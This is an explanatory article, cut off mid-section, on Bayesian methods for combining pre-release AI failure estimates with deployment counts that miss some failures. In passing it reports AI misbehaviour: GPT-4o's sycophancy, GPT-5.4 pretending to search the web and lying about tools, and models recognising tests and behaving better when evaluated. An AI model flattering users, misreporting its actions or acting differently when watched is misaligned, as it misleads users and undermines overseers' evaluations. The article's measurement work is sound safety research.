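# Bayesian updating of pre-release failure estimates with imperfectly detected deployment counts

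## What is estimated before release and what is counted after it

Before releasing an AI model, a company tests it to estimate how often it will fail in a particular way, such as giving out dangerous chemical instructions or claiming to have searched the web when it has not. After release, the company counts the failures of that kind that it detects. The two numbers seldom agree, because the estimate rests on a small sample of use, much of it artificial, and the count omits undetected failures. Bayesian statistics can combine them by expressing a belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution and revising that distribution as data come in.

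### Why tests miss failures

Sample size is the most obvious limit on a pre-release estimate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of 100,000. The probability that m test conversations all pass is 0.99999^m, or approximately e^(−m/100,000). A test of 1,000 conversations will therefore show no failures 99% of the time. Even a test of 100,000 conversations, where the expected number of failures is one, will show none 37% of the time.

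A thousand test conversations without a failure barely help distinguish a failure rate of 10 per million from a rate of 1 per million or zero, because a run with no failures is nearly certain at all three rates. In general, m test conversations can hardly distinguish rates far below 1/m from zero. By contrast, a million deployment conversations at a rate of 10 per million produce ten failures on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

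More tests would fix only the problem of sample size. Jones and colleagues also note that deployment queries may differ from test queries and be more likely to produce failures. Tests are also limited to the failures they are set up to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear to the company by Sunday, and it began to restore the older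 version on Monday. The failure was hardly rare, but ten times as many test conversations would not have exposed it without a measure of sycophancy.

Developers have begun to publish forecast failure rates and check them against the rates observed in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for several OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

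### Why counts fall short of the truth

Deployment removes the shortage of data. A count of 12 failures over several million real conversations looks like a measurement, with nothing left to estimate. But a failure enters the count only if a user or a monitoring system notices it, somebody or something records it, and a reviewer confirms it. Losses at each step multiply. If half of all failures draw notice, 40% of those end up in a record, and reviewers confirm half of the recorded ones, the count holds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or one failure in ten. (These percentages are only for illustration.)

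Developers can be slow to confirm failures even when users complain. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model. Users began to report the problem in early August, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes those first reports as hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. In a further passage, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company explains that its evaluations did not capture what users were describing and that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These controls are a sensible protection for users, but they lower the share of failures that the developer can confirm. The following April, Anthropic published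 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* after a month of investigating complaints that it eventually traced to three separate product changes.

Public counts are far less complete. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that a raw incident count combines how readily people report, how much use there is, and how often use leads to harm. Their example is conversations in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. After removing duplicates and composite stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD's news-based incident monitor. From usage figures and OpenAI's published data, they estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

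Those estimates are rough because they extend figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the database mostly contains cases that ended in physical harm or a lawsuit. Still, no plausible correction would bring the two sets of numbers close together. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a lower bound on the true total. One fault they list in raw counts is that people read missing data as an absence of harm.

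Their case also shows why a count should be reported with a denominator. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 between the two years, but the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of harm per conversation fell.

### The four quantities

Four symbols are enough to set the problem out:

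- λ (lambda), the true failure rate, is how often the deployed model fails in the specified way per million conversations, whether or not anyone notices.
- n, the exposure, is the amount of use over which the developer counts failures, in millions of conversations.
- p, the detection probability, is the chance that a failure which occurs gets noticed, recorded and confirmed.
- k, the detected count, is the number of confirmed failures recorded during the exposure.

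Exposure is an old term in reliability engineering. Idaho National Laboratory's glossary defines exposure time as the time during which the events of interest can occur, and requires stated units, such as reactor-critical-years. For a chatbot, the natural unit is the conversation, since the chatbot can fail in each one.

Even with λ and n fixed, chance moves the number of failures about. The standard description of that variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. If every failure is detected, so that p = 1, the probability of counting exactly k failures is

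P(k | λ) = (λn)^k e^(−λn) / k!

The mean and variance of the count are both λn. At a true rate of 10 per million, a million conversations give ten failures on average with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the count falls between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. A count of 7 one month and 13 the next is not a sign that the model has changed. A count of zero would be surprising, since its probability is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

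### From a prior to a posterior

The Poisson formula goes from a known rate to a probable count. A developer has the opposite problem, with a count in hand and the rate unknown, and Bayes' rule makes the reversal:

posterior for λ ∝ prior for λ × P(k | λ)

The prior is the distribution of belief about λ before seeing the deployment data, and the posterior is the distribution afterward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the omitted constant makes the total probability equal one. Updating shifts probability toward the rates under which the observed count was more probable.

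For a rate, which can be any positive number, the usual choice of prior is the gamma distribution. Gamma(s, r) has a density proportional to λ^(s−1) e^(−rλ), a mean of s/r and a variance of s/r². Its attraction becomes clear on multiplying it by the Poisson formula, of which only the part λ^k e^(−nλ) depends on λ. The product is

λ^(s+k−1) e^(−(r+n)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, Gamma(s + k, r + n). The update consists of two additions: the count goes into s and the exposure goes into r. It is therefore natural to read s as "failures seen" and r as "exposure seen". The open textbook Bayes Rules, in *Chapter 5 Conjugate Families*, has a homely example. One of its authors wanted to estimate how many fraud-risk phone calls arrived per day, guessed about 5 with a reasonable range from 2 to 7, and settled on Gamma(10, 2) as a prior. The guess carries the same weight as a record of ten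 calls in two days.

Those ten calls can be hypothetical, because the two parameters express how firmly a person holds a belief, in the same units as the data that will later revise it. A real belief about a rate doesn't have to follow the gamma shape either. Statisticians like that shape because it keeps the algebra short and shows the separate contributions of prior and data, but a computer can handle others.

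The running example is a developer whose pre-release belief about λ, in failures per million conversations, is Gamma(2, 0.2). Its mean is 2/0.2 = 10 per million. The belief has the weight of two failures seen in 0.2 million conversations. This is little evidence, so the belief is broad, with 90% of the probability between about 1.8 and 24 per million.

The developer releases the model and watches the first million conversations, so that n = 1. Suppose for now that detection is perfect. If no failure occurs, the posterior is Gamma(2 + 0, 0.2 + 1) = Gamma(2, 1.2), and the mean drops from 10 to 2/1.2 = 1.7 per million. Other counts lead elsewhere:

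| Failures counted in the first million conversations | Belief about λ | Mean | Central 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before release) | Gamma(2, 0.2) | 10 | 1.8 to 24 |
| 0 | Gamma(2, 1.2) | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.0 |
| 5 | Gamma(7, 1.2) | 5.8 | 2.7 to 9.9 |
| 10 | Gamma(12, 1.2) | 10 | 5.8 to 15 |
| 30 | Gamma(32, 1.2) | 26.7 | 19 to 35 |

With ten failures the mean stays where it was and the range shrinks by more than half, since the data agree with the estimate and add weight to it. In every row the new mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate k/n:

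(s + k)/(r + n) = [r/(r + n)] × (s/r) + [n/(r + n)] × (k/n)

Here the estimate has a weight of 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, and the count has five sixths. They would have had equal weight after only 200,000 conversations. With perfect detection, deployment evidence therefore soon far outweighs a pre-release estimate of this strength.

A count of zero is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when monitoring misses some failures. If monitoring catches one failure in ten and the true rate matches the forecast of 10 per million, the developer will record an average of one failure per million conversations, and will record none in a million conversations 37% of the time. This random loss of events from a count is called thinning. Cutting the estimate to 1.7 because of such a zero would be a mistake, and possibly a dangerous one.

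The detection probability p is usually uncertain too, so it needs its own prior. The customary choice is a beta distribution rather than a gamma, because p must lie between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α + β), and its parameters work much like the gamma's, with α representing failures caught and β failures missed. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every value of p equally credible. If the monitoring turns out to have caught three of ten failures known to have occurred, updating the flat prior adds 3 to α and 7 to β, which gives Beta(4, 8), with a mean of one third. Ten known failures still leave considerable doubt about p, and a developer may have no such list.

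Two assumptions simplify the later calculations. The first is that the exposure n is known. This is reasonable for a developer with its own logs but much less so for outsiders, who can rarely find out how much people use a given system, as Mengesha and colleagues observe. The second is that every counted failure is real, so the only counting errors are missed failures. The section on measuring the detection probability drops this second assumption.

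The prior for λ may be wrong, and the count k is too low by an unknown factor. We still have to decide which to rely on and when the counts should replace the estimate.

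## Turning test results into a prior for deployed behaviour

The running example took the belief Gamma(2, 0.2) as given. A developer can build such a belief from its own tests in four steps. It turns test counts into rates, weights those rates by how people use the model, estimates the rates that are too low for ordinary tests to measure, and widens the resulting distribution because deployment never quite matches the tests.

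### From test counts to rates

Suppose a test of N conversations produces K failures. Dividing K by N gives a rate of zero whenever K is zero, which would mean that the failure can never happen. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which puts the rate at

(K + ½)/(N + 1)

This is the mean of a posterior distribution. The prior is Beta(½, ½), which has the weight of half a failure and half a success, and the test updates it to Beta(K + ½, N − K + ½). When failures are rare, the posterior is almost identical to Gamma(K + ½, N), with N in millions if the rate is per million, so test results can be used directly in the gamma arithmetic of the previous section.

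The extra half failure barely changes the estimate when a test finds 150 failures, but it supplies the whole numerator when a test finds none. A test of 500,000 conversations without a failure gives a smoothed rate of 1 per million, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3.8 per million. Laplace smoothing, (K + 1)/(N + 2), starts from the flat prior instead and gives 2 per million. The data are not enough to determine which estimate is better.

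### Weighting by how people use the model

Testers deliberately choose hard cases, so the raw failure rate from their tests is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, report results on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in response to 21.0% of them. Williams and colleagues report that it did so in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses in ChatGPT traffic, about 330 times less often.

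No single conversion factor would correct this, because the same comparison gives a factor of about 60 for sexual content and about 1,200 for violence. The order of the categories can also reverse. Violence was the more frequent failure on the hard prompts, at 16.9% against 6.7% for sexual content, but sexual content was eight times as frequent as violence in real traffic.

The remedy is to estimate a separate failure rate r for each kind of use and weight it by w, that kind's share of deployment:

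λ = Σ w·r

In the running example, suppose the developer distinguishes three kinds of use, one of which is attacks. The developer first runs a small test made up largely of attacks, then adds many more conversations of the other two kinds. Contributions to λ are in failures per million conversations, after Jeffreys smoothing.

| Kind of use | Share of use | Small test | Contribution to λ | Enlarged test | Contribution to λ |
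|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 98.99% | 0 in 2,000 | 247 | 0 in 500,000 | 1.0 |
| Sensitive topics | 1% | 0 in 3,000 | 1.7 | 2 in 25,000 | 1.0 |
| Attempts to make the model fail | 0.01% | 150 in 5,000 | 3.0 | 150 in 5,000 | 3.0 |
| All | 100% | 150 in 10,000 | 252 | 152 in 530,000 | 5.0 |

The raw failure rate in the small test is 1.5%, or 15,000 per million. Weighting by use lowers this to 252 per million, but 247 of those come from ordinary requests, where the test found no failures. That figure is the half failure added by smoothing, divided by 2,000 conversations and multiplied by the 99% of use that ordinary requests make up. To get a lower estimate, the developer has to run more tests on ordinary requests, even though failures are rarest there. The enlarged test gives 5 per million, one three-thousandth of the raw rate.

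The total depends as much on the usage shares as on the failure rates. If attacks made up 0.1% of conversations instead of 0.01%, the total would be about 32 per million.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply the same correction to each failure, weighting it by its task type's share of deployment divided by that type's share of the tests. In the small test above, a failure on an ordinary request would count as about five failures, and a failure under attack as 0.0002. Their statistical guarantee holds only if this ratio is known and has an upper limit, but a developer has to forecast the mix of tasks in deployment.

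### Replaying real conversations

Testing on a random sample of real use removes the need for explicit weights. Williams and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with a method called deployment simulation. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then wrote the next response, and GPT-5 Thinking labelled it, using a fixed prompt for each kind of failure. The share of responses with a given failure was the forecast. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way.

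The study followed 20 categories of failure, from harassment to lying about tools, through four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series of reasoning models. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and API use, so the rates describe only part of the traffic. The rates are also per response, so a developer that counts conversations has to convert them, because a conversation with five responses has roughly five chances to fail.

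Across 60 pairs of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because 40 of the pairs are retrospective and some failures are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, and any forecast that ranks the categories roughly correctly will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

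Predicting how failure rates will change between releases is harder. Among the disallowed-content categories that also had Challenging Prompts results, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures in any release and so predicted no change. The simulation did predict better, but part of its lead arises because a set of hard prompts can show little once a model passes all of them.

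Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat a repeat of GPT-5.2's rates, but the main statistical test did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less.

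The paper reports that the team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. The forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes but made partly after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) omits this detail and describes them only as pre-registered. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors. Correcting them moved the p-value for the comparison with the Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team no longer calls that result confirmatory. The p-value on the original March forecasts was 0.13.

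Models often recognize artificial tests and may behave better in them, a problem that replayed conversations solve. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Reasoning about the oversight process appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those from alignment evaluations.

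Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis of more models, reports a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, with 95% of the forecasts falling within a factor of about 11. Old chat logs contain little agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and errors were some 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to it.

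Simulating agents is difficult even with private data, because a tool's output may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When that model had the original transcript, the code as it was at the time and other aids, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

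### Rates too low to count

Replay still estimates rates by counting failures, so it can't measure the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the lower limit of its simulation at about one failure in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. Many of the failures that would matter most are rarer than that, and there are three approaches to estimating their rates.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the failure. They extrapolate from the highest values in the test set to the higher values that a larger set would contain. The method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then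 for large n, −log(−log Q(n)) should rise linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the test set.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. Straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst query in 100,000 would then fail about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test had a failure probability above 1 in 10,000.

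In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts made from 900 queries for a deployment of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. A prior for λ depends more on the combined risk from all queries. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, made from 1,000 test queries, had an average error of 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20. Such a forecast can help distinguish a one-in-a-thousand failure from a one-in-a-billion one, but a prior based on it has to be very wide.

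**Importance sampling.** Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make rare outputs common and then correct for having done so. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version of it, sample responses x to a query c from the unsafe version, and average

[p_target(x | c) / p_unsafe(x | c)] × h(x)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The average is an unbiased estimate of the real model's failure probability. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

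Its results also show how misleading a single query can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when the researchers took only its most likely response. When they allowed 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording had an even larger effect. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another small model, went from about one in a million to 19% with the paraphrase, out of 25, most likely to produce one. A precise probability for one wording therefore can't replace an average over the wordings people use. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have.

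Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do not use the weights. They write a small probability as a product of larger ones, such as the chance that a response is long and the chance that a long response is very long, and estimate each in turn. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the resulting probabilities as estimates of how often a failure occurs in deployment.

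Extrapolation and importance sampling both require a definition of the failure. For types of failure nobody has seen yet, statisticians estimate the **missing mass**, the probability that the next observation belongs to a new type. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 20 types of failure each occur exactly once in 10,000 test sessions, the estimated chance of a new type in the next session is about 0.2%.

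Developers tend to keep testing until the figure looks low enough, but a confidence bound calculated for a fixed sample size loses its guarantee if checked repeatedly. Li and colleagues derive an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. It works like a series of bets that the missing mass is below a threshold. The bets win a little in each session without a new type of failure and lose a lot whenever a new type appears. Large winnings would be improbable if the missing mass were above the threshold, so they justify stopping.

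In a set of real coding-agent sessions with 538 types of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify a missing mass below 10%. That bound is 100,000 per million, and the rates in the running example are ten thousand times lower. Such a bound also doesn't belong in the prior for λ, which concerns one specified failure, because it limits the combined rate of all the failures for which nobody has yet defined a λ.

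### Transport error

All of these estimates describe the model under test conditions. Transport error is the factor T that separates them from deployment:

λ = T × forecast

Jones and colleagues in effect set T to 1, since they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The deployment-simulation study makes it possible to measure T instead, by dividing GPT-5.4's observed rate in each category by the forecast. Here are seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses:

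| Category | Forecast | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

Across all 20 categories, the ratios have a geometric mean of 1.48, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.80. If T follows a lognormal distribution with these values, observed rates will typically be about 1.5 times the forecast, and 90% of them will lie between 0.4 and 5.5 times the forecast.

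One large forecasting error accounts for much of the spread. GPT-5.4 pretended to search the web while using its browser as a calculator, and it did so 21 times as often as forecast. Without that category, the two figures fall to 1.29 and 0.51. But excluding it would be hard to defend, because a developer cannot know in advance which forecast will be badly wrong. The upward shift also seems to recur across releases. In the nine disallowed-content categories with published rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the geometric mean ratios are about 1.3, 1.4 and 1.3 respectively.

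In the running example, the correction moves the centre of the forecast from 5 to 7.4 per million, with a log standard deviation of 0.8. A gamma distribution with s = 2 has almost exactly that spread for any r, because the standard deviation of its logarithm is √(π²/6 − 1) ≈ 0.80. Its geometric mean is 1.53/r, which equals 7.4 when r is about 0.21. Rounding r to 0.2 gives Gamma(2, 0.2), the prior the running example started with.

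The prior therefore has the weight of only two failures because of transport error, and the size of the test has little effect. Replaying ten times as many conversations would sharpen the forecast of 5 per million but would not reduce the uncertainty in T. Even at the smaller spread of 0.51, the prior would have the weight of only about four failures. The gamma shape understates the chance of a very high failure rate, since its 99th percentile is 33 per million and the lognormal's is 47.

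The ratios already include some sampling error, so adding the forecast's own sampling error in full would count part of it twice. They also compare two outputs of the same graders. If the graders miss half of all failures both before and after release, the ratio is unaffected but the forecast is half what it should be. A developer that knows how much its test graders miss should correct the forecast separately for those misses.

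The same distribution probably would not work for a catastrophic failure, such as practical help with a biological weapon. The 20 ratios come from categories that GPT-5.4 showed at least 22 times per million responses, and a catastrophic failure may be thousands of times rarer. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment the largest error would have been about 2.5 times. That is encouraging for everyday failures, but old conversations cannot show what people will attempt with abilities that earlier models lacked, and attackers adapt to each new model. The simulation also replays a single response, while serious harm may take many steps with tools. The graders might also fail to detect a model that hides its intentions.

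Nobody has measured T for such failures, so doubling the log standard deviation to 1.6 would be a judgement rather than an estimate. The 90% range would then extend a factor of 14 either side of the centre, and the prior would have the weight of less than one failure.

### Borrowing from other categories and earlier models

A developer rarely has enough data on one failure in one model, but it may have records of many failures in several models. A hierarchical model uses them together. It treats each category's log ratio as a draw from a common distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and estimates that distribution from all the categories at once. If a category's own log ratio is x, with sampling variance v, the combined estimate is

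(τ²x + vμ)/(τ² + v)

Suppose a category has a ratio of 3.5, but its forecast is based on only two failures, so v is about ½. With μ = 0.39 and τ² = 0.64, from the 20 categories above, the estimate falls to 2.4. The estimate for a category with hundreds of failures would stay close to its observed ratio. Estimates for sparse categories therefore depend more on data from the other categories. The same calculation works across successive models.

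Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that assessors have used such two-stage models for nuclear safety systems, but see two drawbacks. The assessor has to state a prior for the common distribution, which is harder than stating one for a single failure rate. The systems also have to be similar enough for experience with one to bear on another, which is often hard to show for software. Similarity is a fair concern for language models too, since two releases with similar names may differ in training, tools and users.

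A simpler option is to take the predecessor's failure record as the prior for its successor. The old rate is a reasonable centre for the prior, as long as the prior is wide enough to allow for change between releases. The ratios of GPT-5.4's observed rates to GPT-5.2's have a geometric mean of about 1.2 and a log standard deviation of 0.77, close to the simulation's 0.80. The failed test against GPT-5.2's rates therefore favours this option, but that result depends heavily on the browser-as-calculator category. Without that category, the simulation's spread drops to 0.51 and the predecessor's only to 0.75. The old model's posterior is usually far too narrow to use as the prior. GPT-5.2's harassment rate rests on roughly 110 failures in 200,000 conversations, which would give the prior 50 times the weight that the observed changes between releases justify.

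Littlewood and colleagues show that using an old system's distribution as the prior for a new system gives optimistic predictions once the new system has run for a while without failing, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable. A developer therefore cannot assume that the old model's record is a cautious prior just because the new model is better.

For example, suppose the old model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 100 per million conversations. The new model's rate is 0.1 if the old one's is 0.1, and 1 if the old one's is 100, so it is never worse. The new model then completes a million conversations without a failure, under perfect detection. If the developer uses the old model's distribution as its prior, it rules out 100, because that rate would almost certainly have produced failures, and concludes that the rate is 0.1. If it uses the correct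 distribution, it cannot rule out a rate of 1, because a model with that rate has a 37% chance of completing a million conversations without a failure. The posterior mean is then 0.36 per million, more than three times as high. The old prior gives too low an estimate because the improvement reduced the higher possible rate from one that a million failure-free conversations would rule out to one that they would not.

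## Updating the estimate when only some failures are detected

Suppose the developer in the running example confirms three failures in the first million conversations after release. Its prior, Gamma(2, 0.2), led it to expect ten. Whether three is evidence of a lower failure rate than expected depends on how many failures its monitoring misses, so the calculation must include the detection probability p.

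### Detected and missed counts

Let u be the number of failures that occur but go unrecorded, so that k + u failures occur in all. The chance of a particular k and u is the Poisson probability of k + u failures, multiplied by the binomial probability that the monitoring catches exactly k of them:

P(k, u) = [(nλ)^(k+u) e^(−nλ) / (k+u)!] × [(k+u)! / (k! u!)] p^k (1−p)^u

The factor (k+u)! cancels. Splitting e^(−nλ) into e^(−nλp) and e^(−nλ(1−p)) then separates the expression into two parts:

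P(k, u) = [(nλp)^k e^(−nλp) / k!] × [(nλ(1−p))^u e^(−nλ(1−p)) / u!]

Given λ and p, the detected and missed counts are independent Poisson variables with means nλp and nλ(1−p), respectively. Sarabia and Shahtahmassebi (2015), in *Bayesian Estimation of Incomplete Data Using Conditionally Specified Priors*, derive the distribution of the detected count by summing over every possible true count.

For a given failure rate, the detected and missed counts are independent. The model fixes the rate but leaves the total number of failures to chance, so a high detected count indicates a high total rather than a low missed count. If the total were fixed at ten, the counts would be dependent, because each extra detection would mean one fewer miss.

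### When the detection probability is known

As a function of λ, the probability of the detected count is proportional to λ^k e^(−npλ). This is the earlier formula with np in place of n, so the update is still two additions:

posterior for λ = Gamma(s + k, r + np)

A monitoring system that catches one failure in five over a million conversations therefore gives as much information about λ as one that catches every failure in 200,000. Three detected failures in a million conversations lead to the following posteriors:

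| Detection probability p | Posterior for λ | Mean | Central 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamma(5, 1.2) | 4.2 | 1.6 to 7.6 |
| 0.5 | Gamma(5, 0.7) | 7.1 | 2.8 to 13 |
| 0.3 | Gamma(5, 0.5) | 10 | 3.9 to 18 |
| 0.2 | Gamma(5, 0.4) | 12.5 | 4.9 to 23 |
| 0.1 | Gamma(5, 0.3) | 16.7 | 6.6 to 31 |

The same three detected failures lower the mean from 10 to 4.2 per million if monitoring detects every failure, and raise it to 12.5 if monitoring detects one in five. The mean stays at 10 when the detection probability p is 0.3, because a rate of 10 per million would then produce three detected failures on average.

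With p = 0.2, the formula for missed failures gives a mean of 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, so the best estimate of the total, including the 3 detected failures, is 13. The standard deviation of the missed count is about 5.5, which reflects both uncertainty about λ and ordinary Poisson variation.

Dividing the count by p and then treating detection as perfect makes the posterior too narrow, because it gives three observations the weight of fifteen. With three detected failures and p = 0.2, the adjusted count is 15 and the posterior is Gamma(17, 1.2), which has a mean of 14.2 and a 90% range from 9 to 20. The correct 90% range is 4.9 to 23.

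### When the detection probability is uncertain

A developer that doesn't know p can give it a Beta(α, β) prior, independent of the prior for λ. Multiplying the two priors by the Poisson probability of k gives a joint posterior for both quantities:

λ^(s+k−1) e^(−rλ) × p^(α+k−1) (1−p)^(β−1) × e^(−nλp)

Integrating over p leaves the posterior for λ alone:

posterior for λ ∝ λ^(s+k−1) e^(−rλ) ₁F₁(α+k; α+β+k; −nλ)

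Here ₁F₁ is the confluent hypergeometric function, which statistical software can evaluate. In this formula it equals the average of e^(−nλp) when p follows Beta(α + k, β).

For the running prior and a flat prior on p, the answer is much simpler. Write x = λp for the detected rate and y = λ(1−p) for the missed rate. The prior density of λ and p is proportional to λe^(−0.2λ), and changing variables from λ and p to x and y divides it by λ. What remains is

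e^(−0.2x) × e^(−0.2y)

so x and y are independent, each with the distribution Gamma(1, 0.2) and a mean of 5. The count depends only on x. It turns the distribution of x into Gamma(1 + k, 0.2 + n) and leaves that of y alone. Since λ = x + y,

posterior mean of λ = 5 + (k + 1)/(n + 0.2)

With k = 3 and n = 1, the updated mean is 8.3 per million, with a central 90% range of 2.5 to 19. Fixing p at its average of 0.5 would have given a mean of 7.1 and a range of 2.8 to 13, but would have left out the possibility that detection is very poor and the failure rate correspondingly high. A count of five would leave the mean at exactly 10, because the developer expected to detect five failures.

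The constant 5 is the mean missed rate. It does not shrink as exposure grows, because λ and p are not separately identifiable from counts. It equals 1/r, so it grows without bound as the prior weakens. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) cites a related 1998 result by Moreno and Girón that a uniform prior on p, combined with one of the standard uninformative priors on λ, gives an infinite posterior mean for the rate and for the true count. A developer therefore can't avoid choosing a prior by making it as vague as possible.

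In the first million conversations, the chance that the monitoring missed no failures beyond the three it detected is one in six, and the chance that it missed ten or more is 16%. These figures would be the same if the developer had detected no failures or thirty. A higher count suggests a higher failure rate, and so more misses, but it also suggests better detection, and so fewer misses. The two effects cancel exactly when s = α + β, as they do here. When p is known, only the first effect remains, and a higher count always implies more missed failures.

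The joint posterior belongs to a five-parameter family that Moreno and Girón, among others, proposed as a prior for this problem, so an analyst can include a second month of data by adding its count and exposure to the first month's. Sarabia and Shahtahmassebi object that the family allows only negative correlation between λ and p, and they offer a broader one with eleven adjustable parameters. The data change only three of these, and the other eight keep the values the analyst set, however large the dataset.

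### Several products, periods or failure types

Market researchers worked on this model before it was applied to AI. *Why Does the NBD Model Work?* (Schmittlein, Bemmaor and Morrison, 1985) studies a model of how often households buy a type of product and which brand they choose. The mathematics is the same if "choosing the brand" is replaced with "recording the purchase", and the paper recommends the model for consumer panels that miss some purchases. *A Note on Modelling Underreported Poisson Counts* (Fader and Hardie, 2000) derives formulas for the separate posteriors of the main quantities and applies them to purchases of port wine.

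These models describe every unit with the same distributions. A developer with several products has more to go on, since it knows how they differ. The Poisson-logistic model, which Winkelmann and Zimmermann introduced in 1993, uses such differences. For product i,

k_i ~ Poisson(n_i λ_i p_i)

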